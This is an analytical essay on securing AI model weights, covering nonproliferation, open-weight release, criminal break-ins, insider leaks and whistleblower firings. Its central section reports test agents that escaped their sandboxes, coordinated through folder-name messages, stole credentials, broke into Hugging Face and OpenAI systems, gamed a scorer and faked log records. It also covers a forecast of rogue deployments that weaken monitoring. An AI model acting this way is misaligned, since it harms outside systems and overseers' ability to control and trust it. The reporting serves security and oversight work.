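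Training a model to any particular level of ability won't stay expensive. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. Someone who wants help with a bioweapon needs a fixed level of ability, which doesn't have to be the frontier. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

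Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite estimates that each year better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about three, and chips give about 1.3 times as much computing for the money. If both trends held, a $200 million training run would cost about $13 million to match after two years and about $860,000 after four. That would be less than RAND thinks a ransomware gang could spend on a break-in, though the gang would still need people who know how to train a model.

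Toner concludes that nonproliferation can only delay the spread of dangerous AI abilities. She calls the period between such an ability appearing at the frontier and spreading widely an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare, for instance by making power grids more secure or stockpiling protective equipment. She supports limited measures to lengthen the buffer and values the existing practice of keeping frontier models private for a while. She objects to trying to stop the spread indefinitely, because the attempt would become more invasive and less effective every year.

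Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical, estimating in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nonproliferation gains a few months at most. They also argue that it relies on a single barrier, so one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be worse in a society that had prepared no other defences.

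The value of delaying the spread of weights by a few months depends on how long defences take to build. In hacking, a few months can help a great deal, as Mythos Preview showed. Amodei worries that biology is different, because a capable model might let attackers quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while building a defence would take years at best. A six-month delay would then achieve little by itself, so someone who fears biological weapons most has a reason to want weights kept secure for much longer than Toner does.

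### Keeping the model where somebody can watch it

Guarding weights is useful even if no terrorist wants them. As long as a model runs only in a few known data centres, the monitoring a company uses to enforce its own rules could also help governments enforce a treaty.

Governments would want such a treaty to bind everyone, because a state that restricts only its own AI may still be harmed by other countries' systems and will have weakened its own industry (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). So each state needs evidence that the others are complying.

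If two governments agreed not to use their models for some dangerous purpose, inspectors could count the chips at declared data centres and check what they were used for. But if copies of the models were running elsewhere, clean records at the declared sites would prove little. A government that cheated by running a secret copy could also blame it on thieves.

Inference, which means running a model after training, is especially hard to monitor. A very large training run needs thousands of chips, so it is relatively conspicuous, but a copy of the model can run on a few dozen. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping the weights in the data centre that trained them, or in a handful of others, so that inspectors know where all inference happens. They warn in a heading that this "May Be the Only Chance to Monitor Inference". In 2024 they thought it would take one to five years to make this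 work, given enough effort.

The security would have to be unusually good because the host government may be the one trying to cheat. It must hold against that government's own staff, and the other government must be able to check it. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors would even have to worry about hidden weaknesses in the chips. Each side would let a rival study defences partly meant to keep that rival out.

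Weight security can also serve the opposite aim. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if export controls and strong weight security preserved the American lead, the United States might not need an agreement, at least in the short term. Chinese officials could easily suspect that preserving this lead was the real purpose, as Soviet officials did with the Baruch Plan. Delaney suggests that people who welcome deterrence by sabotage might oppose RAND's top security level, SL5, so that each country can see into the other's projects.

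Some people in the industry want verification. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed still needed years of research.

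### If theft is dangerous, why allow publication?

Developers who publish weights give them to criminals and terrorists along with everyone else. Someone who fears this spread must object to publication as well as theft. Kapoor and Narayanan ask those who want extraordinary controls to say whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for each release or limit where researchers can travel. They expect the demands to grow as models improve unless a limit is stated.

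Someone who fears that China will steal a model's weights should also fear an American company publishing them, unless the model adds little to what China already has, because publication gives the weights to the Chinese state too. People who want the United States to win may still welcome American open models as competition for Chinese ones. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that the industry letter followed the debut of Kimi K3, and its signatories present open weights as a way to extend American leadership.

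The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, criticises Anthropic's use of the China argument on similar grounds. Anthropic sells to the US government, so its complaint is that the wrong state might have the capability, which the firm says is "not a safety argument". The criticism is fair about Amodei's main worry, that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than the United States, but it overlooks his next worry, that anyone might misuse a powerful model, wherever it came from.

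The open letter makes a serious case for open models. Startups, universities and hospitals can adapt them, run them on their own machines and keep their data in-house. Competition lowers prices, and outside researchers can look for faults. The letter argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. It also points out that intruders can breach closed models, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

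A gang that steals a closed model has something most defenders lack, whereas a published model reaches both sides at once. This matters a good deal in hacking, because the ability to find a flaw also helps to fix it. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been free, outperform unaided people and have become standard tools for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

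Amodei doubts that wide access generally favours defenders and wants tests to settle the question. Commercial interests don't show who is right. Anthropic sells closed models and many signatories sell chips or hosting that open models need, but Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell mostly closed models.

There are few hard figures for the benefits of publishing model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, relies partly on estimates for open-source software, including one from a 2024 study that it would add about 2.2 per cent to GDP. These estimates may be a poor guide to the benefits of AI models. Still, a published model benefits many law-abiding people, while a stolen model held by a gang brings them almost no benefit. This is one reason to treat theft and publication differently even when the risk from each copy is the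 same.

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can first test the model, remove dangerous training material and warn defenders, while a thief takes the model in whatever state it is in. The Next Web objects that restricting a category of model only takes it away from people who follow the rules. That is a strong objection to a ban on open weights, but securing weights against theft mainly burdens thieves and the company that pays for the security.

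Several positions lie between a ban on open models and unrestricted release, and *Beyond the Binary* rejects the choice between open and closed. Amodei says Anthropic has never sought a ban, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with weaker models exempt. The tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because they endanger China too.

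Under a rule like that, someone who worries about weights spreading to anyone can support publishing most models and oppose publishing a few. But the developer of a model that fails the tests still has the weights, probably still uses them internally, and now knows that they are dangerous in anyone's hands. Keeping such a model unpublished protects people only if nobody can steal the weights.

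## Break-ins by criminals and by AI agents

Criminals and AI agents both broke into AI companies in 2026. Public accounts of those break-ins list passwords, source code, datasets and billing records among the losses, but no frontier model weights. There is no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights by breaking into an AI company.

### What criminals have taken so far

Fireworks, a Californian company that supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), a well-known, financially motivated criminal group carried out the first. It took account and billing details, along with secrets, which are passwords and digital keys that give people or programs access to accounts. In the second, intruders attacked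 a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. From there they reached the company's development machines, ran their own program, and got datasets and "other AI-related data".

That last phrase could cover models that customers had tuned for themselves, though Greig doesn't mention weights. Gangs already know how to make money from the rest. For many purposes a stolen key is also more useful to a criminal than a stolen model, because it may give immediate access to a capable AI service without the need to rent chips, and the customer gets the bill.

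The second break-in came through a supplier. A developer that keeps weights on rented servers can be attacked the same way, however good its own security is.

*Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a break-in at Prime Intellect, which sells access to open AI models. In November an intruder replaced the copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that customers were using with a version that refused almost no requests. The replacement scored the same as the original on two capability tests, so a customer checking only the quality of the answers would not have noticed the change. The intruder used publicly available weights and didn't need to steal any, but swapping the model required control over the systems that served it. An intruder with that much control at a company with closed models could probably have copied the weights.

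AI companies also publish analyses of how people misuse their products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes from these that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools to help with cyberattacks. It describes AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though nobody has systematic figures on how common they are. Criminals evidently do all this without stealing a model, which suggests that demand for weights has been low. But a company mostly sees misuse that passes through its own servers, so its reports would miss a gang running an open-weight or stolen model on private machines.

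### How OpenAI's test agents got into Hugging Face

AI agents carried out the best-documented break-in of 2026, with no criminal directing them. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to see everything the models could do.

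The agents could, however, install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran and that had internet access. They found ways to make it fetch things from the internet for them. They noticed traces of other agents on the same server and began leaving messages in its folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

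About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models and datasets. OpenAI set out the steps in a technical report published in August:

1. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.
2. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset file built so that a Hugging Face server, on opening it, returned its own internal settings, including passwords.
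3. Another flaw let agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers. They ran code on 41 of them and took complete control of at least one.
4. The agents then used the passwords they had collected to reach other systems. They gained administrator-level access to a connected group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Getting from one server to administrator access took less than 13 hours.

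The agents were trying to pass their test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents soon worked out how to produce the right flag without solving the tasks. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

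OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents on the package server | No alert reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | One team saw forbidden internet use and messages between agents |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | An alert about scanning inside the network; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
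| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the takeover and rebuilt the server; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert about unusual account activity; staff stopped the tests |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI connected the attack with its own models only on 20 July, when the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

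### Did the agents reach any weights?

At Hugging Face, the agents used a forged pass to download a private 731-megabyte file from a customer's account. Hugging Face also stores customers' private models, so the same kind of access might have let the agents copy weights, but there is no sign that they did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI's list of what the agents took includes no weights either.

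The events of 19 July inside OpenAI are harder to judge. Agents running a different unreleased model regained control of the package server after they found a signing key and code for forging administrator passes, which earlier agents had left in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. Agents also became administrators of a group of research servers and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud password store, including credentials for its intrusion detection tool.

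OpenAI has not disclosed whether any of those secrets gave access to stored model weights, either in its technical report or in the summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It says customer data and products were unaffected, but that assurance doesn't cover weights. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research model and closely related models. It then moved them to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began "rekeying" them, which normally means encrypting them with new keys. It may have done this because it suspected the weights had been exposed, or as a precaution it would take after any serious break-in.

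Outside evidence doesn't settle the question. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood inquiry to events up to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but the public account of 19 July is OpenAI's.

The alert came at 12:03, the agents read the secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the almost three hours between the last two events, a thief with access to the weights could have copied most of a compressed 2.8-trillion-parameter model over a one-gigabit connection. But these agents never showed that they could move that much data unnoticed. The largest download for which OpenAI gives a size is the 731-megabyte file, about a two-thousandth the size of that model.

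### What a criminal could do with the same agents

OpenAI expects criminals to copy the method. Dalton, who presented the company's findings at the Black Hat security conference, predicted that attackers will soon deliberately use "offensive agent collectives" (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI also expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

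With nobody directing them, OpenAI's agents found and exploited at least five previously unknown flaws in the package server and Hugging Face's systems. A ransomware gang with similar agents could try far more ways into an AI company at once than the ten professionals RAND assumes such a gang has.

The comparison overstates the agents' abilities in some ways. They started inside OpenAI's network with a working login to the package server, while a gang has to get in first. OpenAI also let some of them reason for much longer than its customers can pay for, and it hasn't published the cost. They also benefited from ordinary carelessness, such as passwords left in public and one login shared by many agents. Still, Hugging Face was an outside target for the agents, as it would be for a gang, and they got into its production systems within days.

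The test also gives a rough idea of what a thief could do with a stolen model, because the agents worked without the filters on OpenAI's public products. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged the hacking tasks as unsafe. The research model would have been more valuable to a thief than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was responsible for most of the attack and was not available to customers.

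A gang that stole one developer's best hacking model could use it to help steal another developer's models, or the same developer's next one. This is a reason to protect weights even from criminals who don't want to sell them.

### When the thief is the model

A developer can shut a model down only if it controls every machine that runs it. OpenAI could stop its agents because they were running on its own servers. It ended their tests, then halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July. If the agents had sent a copy of the weights to an outside computer, these steps would not have stopped that copy. Protecting the weights therefore preserves the developer's ability to shut a model down when the threat is the company's own model rather than a foreign state.

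Self-copying needs four things, and the July incident shows some of them more clearly than others.

The agents had a way to send data out, because they had repeatedly reached the internet from machines that OpenAI meant to isolate. It is unknown whether they had access to the weights. They would also have needed somewhere to run a copy, and a large model needs about twenty expensive chips. The agents had no money to rent chips, but they had taken credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and could in principle have rented them through a stolen account.

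There is much less evidence of a motive. No published account shows the agents trying to copy themselves. They were trying to satisfy a scorer, which an agent can do without outliving its test. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials that might help the group. Projects also continued after the agents that started them had finished. An agent that treats the group's work as its goal would have some use for a copy of itself that the company can't switch off.

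As with Nevo's fifty employees, a company that runs many agents should expect some to break rules even if most do not. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few per cent. OpenAI's standard product setup can cut the rate at which agents compromise systems outside their task by more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut here would still have left about seven attackers, though they might not have got as far, because the attack depended on sharing discoveries.

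Agents can also prompt one another to misbehave. One recognised in its written reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. Others refused to take part, and at least one took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. These agents were copies of the same few models, so a company can't assume that an agent is safe because an identical one behaved well.

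Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR and Redwood investigators, worries about a "rogue deployment", in which agents secretly keep themselves running on the company's own chips. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), which gives her personal views, describes how such agents could weaken the monitoring that might expose them and recruit newer, stronger models, until the company had handed them so much work that they effectively controlled it. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up such a deployment within six months of her August essay, and that another jump in ambition and deceptiveness like the recent one could motivate them to try.

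Her forecast is one well-placed person's judgement, and she says the agents she studied were not trying very hard to hide from people. One reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, since the system might just be working very hard to complete its task. The distinction matters for predicting whether a model would copy itself, but it matters less to the security team, because the weights have been taken even if the agent was only trying to pass a test.

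Defences that only watch for data leaving the network would miss a rogue deployment. The company also has to know which models are running on its own machines, and OpenAI found that difficult even when it was looking. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family had been shut down. They later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

### Thefts that nobody would hear about

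The Hugging Face attack became public because the victim noticed it. Other activity by OpenAI's agents came to light months later, or through outsiders. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered in September that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts in May and sent odd files to the company's servers. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. They found no evidence that it led to a breach. People familiar with another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, said OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' role only after an outside safety group found it.

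If a company can miss its own agents attacking other people's systems, it can also miss someone quietly reading a file. Even if it discovers a theft, it may have no reason to announce it unless the law requires it to. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

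Logs may not settle the matter either. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked parts of the record, so that it showed one command while a different one ran. These fakes were small tests aimed at the automated scorer. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Cotra writes that the tampering affected some of the investigators' own logs. She could not rule out that agents rewrote older records after 13 July.

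The absence of known cases is better evidence that thefts for ransom, sale or publication are rare than that thefts for the thief's own use are rare. A gang that steals weights for ransom has to contact the company, one that sells them has to find a buyer, and someone who wants the model to be free publishes it. These thefts tend to become known, although a company might pay a ransom quietly. A state that copies a model to use it has strong reason to hide the theft, and so would a gang that keeps a stolen hacking model for its own attacks.

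The lack of known thefts is weak evidence even about the kinds of theft that would become public, because nobody knows how many people have tried. Suppose there had been 30 serious attempts, all of which failed, and that any success would have become public. The true success rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With only three attempts, it could be as high as 63 per cent. Past attempts also mostly came before attackers had agents like the ones that got into Hugging Face.

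## Leaks by employees, contractors and partners

At least two AI companies have had restricted weights leak and spread across the internet. In both cases the file came from someone with permission to have it, and apparently neither leak involved a break-in.

Insiders are a separate problem because most security, such as firewalls and login checks, is built to keep out people without permission. An authorised engineer may load the weights every day for ordinary work, so copying them for another purpose can look much like doing the job. Insiders also know which unreleased model is worth taking, which a gang would have to find out.

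The people with access include employees, contractors who test models, staff at the cloud companies that host them, and some customers, who run them on their own machines. The developer doesn't hire or supervise most of the outsiders, and may not know their names.

### Why insiders leak

The easiest way for an outsider to motivate a leak is to pay for it. A ransomware gang with the $1 million budget that RAND assumes could offer much of it as a bribe. That may not tempt a senior researcher at a leading company, who can earn more than that in a year, but it would be a very large sum for a contractor paid by the hour. No insider is publicly known to have sold a frontier model's weights.

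Employees who move to a rival have a reason to take know-how, such as code and training methods. Weights are riskier to bring, because the old employer could recognise its model in the rival's product.

An insider who believes AI should be open to all can leak weights without first finding a buyer or a new employer who wants them, and may be less deterred by the threat of prison because they are acting on principle.

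Coercion can make a loyal employee steal model weights, for instance if a gang or a government threatens the employee's relatives. Background checks at hiring would not catch this, because the threat may come years later. No one is known to have used extortion to get a model's weights.

People who leak by accident have no motive, so punishment does little to deter them. Fortune learned of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model from details that a security lapse had left in a public database, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Around the same time, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

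### The weights that did leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one.

Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies, but by then anyone who wanted the files could find them. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smaller models on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford showed that a few hundred dollars of further training could make the smallest model follow instructions much like a commercial chatbot. The researchers had obtained the weights legitimately, but the leak let hobbyists repeat their work.

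In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks. Meta still published Llama 2 in July for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. No serious attack that depended on the leaked files is publicly known, but one would be hard to detect because outsiders can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

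A model made by the French company Mistral leaked through a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people who tried it thought it was close to the best commercial systems. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2.

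Mensch left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the user might consider giving credit, but he didn't demand that Hugging Face take the model down. Hobbyists later built new versions of it, and Mistral kept growing.

Meta and Mistral lost little from their leaks, partly because both were already giving models away. A company whose income depends on keeping its best model private would lose much more. The leaks are also a poor guide to how often such a company's models will leak, because Meta and Mistral had sent the files to outsiders, while the most capable closed models usually stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. But they show that a licence agreement won't keep a file private once many people have it.

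### How outsiders got to use Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let trusted defenders use Claude Mythos Preview without giving them its weights. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports eleven named outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and around 40 other organisations.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Anthropic's Mythos model without authorization. They belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. One of them reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used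 for earlier models. It knew the pattern partly from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members said they were curious, and they used the model, one of the world's most capable at hacking, for "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the access had extended beyond them.

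Accounts differ on when the access began. Bloomberg's source dated it to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release and partner programme (Tech Brew). Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, puts the access "just days after" the release but also says the group had used the model since its launch. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) agrees that access began on launch day but wrongly dates the launch to 10 April. The group had therefore been using Mythos for two weeks when the story broke.

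The group was able to use the model, but no report suggests that it got the weights. Its requests went to a copy running on servers it did not control, where Anthropic or the vendor could log them and cut off its access. The group couldn't retrain the model to remove its refusals or post it online for others.

The case is good evidence that a list of approved organisations doesn't keep outsiders away from a model. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". This is the same problem as with Nevo's fifty employees, but on a much larger scale. The weak point was a vendor, and the person who reportedly helped didn't have to get past any of Anthropic's own defences.

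It is also some of the best evidence that people without government backing want unreleased models. They seem to have been motivated by amusement, which Nevo ranked second among the motives of less capable attackers.

Lindner went further and concluded that China must already have got in. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) asks why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had not. The worry is reasonable when it concerns use of the model. An agency could have bribed or tricked any of those thousands of people, and would have been much better at staying hidden than a group that gave a journalist a demonstration. But nobody has produced evidence that this happened, and the group's route would not have led a spy to the weights, because partners don't need a copy of them to send requests to the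 model.

Anthropic's partner programme limited the damage because it did not give partners the weights. If Anthropic had sent the weights to 50 organisations, as Mistral sent its model to early customers, the same contractor's employee might have been able to publish them.

### Insiders in court

Court records on insiders mostly concern people accused of taking documents and code. The alleged beneficiaries include an American rival as well as China.

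The main conviction linked to China is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Prosecutors said that from 2022 to 2023 he uploaded thousands of confidential pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account, while working with one Chinese start-up and founding another. He pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Only economic espionage requires intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents.

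xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has accused its former staff of taking secrets to an American competitor. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI itself, which denied wanting anyone's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026, with permission to amend it. She found that it described what former xAI employees had done but gave no facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal or had used what they took.

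A second prosecution involves neither China nor a rival company. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had been an OpenAI engineer since July 2025. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI believes someone installed it two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

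Prosecutors suggest that the engineer's motive was a job. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, says a court filing describes frequent messages from a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an upcoming AI project in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors cited the messages to argue that he might flee. They have not proved that he made any recording for the Saudi government, and his lawyer has said he looks forward to defending the case.

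| Accused | What the insider allegedly took or tried to get | Alleged beneficiary | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Documents on AI chips and data centre software | Chinese companies and the Chinese government | Jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Confidential files about Grok | OpenAI, where he had accepted a job | Civil suit, filed August 2025 |
| OpenAI, sued by xAI | Secrets carried by former xAI staff | OpenAI | Judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026, with leave to amend |
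| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Recordings of executives' meetings | Unproven; prosecutors cite Saudi ties | Charged October 2026; on a $1 million bond that prosecutors want revoked |

Alfozan is charged with intercepting conversations, not with stealing trade secrets. A judge ordered him held on 19 October (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026), but he was out on bond by late November (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). By 3 December prosecutors were asking a judge to send him back to jail (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

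None of these cases involved weights. They support the claim that insiders betray AI companies for reasons unrelated to Beijing, but they don't show that insiders will steal weights next. One possible reason weights weren't taken is that documents are more useful to a rival with its own chips and engineers, because they also explain how to build the next model. Another is that weights are better guarded and much larger. Ding could take secrets a few pages at a time, but moving 2.8 terabytes that way would be slow.

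Court cases also undercount insider theft, because a company has to notice the theft and then be willing to discuss its secrets in front of a judge. A company that catches an employee early may prefer to dismiss the person quietly.

### When leak controls reach people who raise concerns

A company that wants to stop leaks will watch its staff more closely and punish people who break the rules on sensitive information. Those measures also affect employees who talk to outsiders because they think something at the company is unsafe.

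The two can be hard to tell apart, as when OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI says it found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to a company statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not published the details.

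The three gave their side in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, in speech only, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and the letter adds that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation as it went along.
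- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets. He denies ever sharing any. He was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

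All three also deny being the source of a September news story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Someone looking for a leaker would find that suspicious, but the setting is common among people who care about security, and Greenblatt was one of the outside investigators OpenAI had let in.

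The public evidence isn't enough to establish who is right. The researchers have given specific explanations, but they have an interest in the outcome, and OpenAI may know things it hasn't disclosed. The accounts are also partly compatible, since the three could have broken written rules, as OpenAI says, by working the way they say everyone around them had worked until then.

Wang thought that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If many of her former colleagues agree, they will say less, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases. OpenAI's research leadership answered in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

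In 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said, in an account covered by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, that he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes an open letter from the same year, in which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about risks.

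This matters for weight security because employees are often the first to see a weakness. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October about the dismissals. According to Constantin, their letter says that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly defended the quick testing by pointing to the release schedule. Employees may also be the only people who could tell the public that a model had been stolen. And someone being blackmailed by a gang is more likely to tell the company if the company doesn't treat every admission as a breach of trust.

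US trade-secret law gives whistleblowers limited protection. It shields people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. An outside evaluator such as METR is neither, and many safety concerns don't involve breaking any law.

Protecting weights should intrude less on employees than protecting know-how. Nobody can pass on a terabyte-sized file in a conversation, so a company can tightly control who copies the weights without knowing whom its employees talk to. An employee can reveal a training method in a single message, so a company determined to keep its methods secret has much more reason to look at phones and limit outside contacts. Nobody has accused the three researchers of taking weights.

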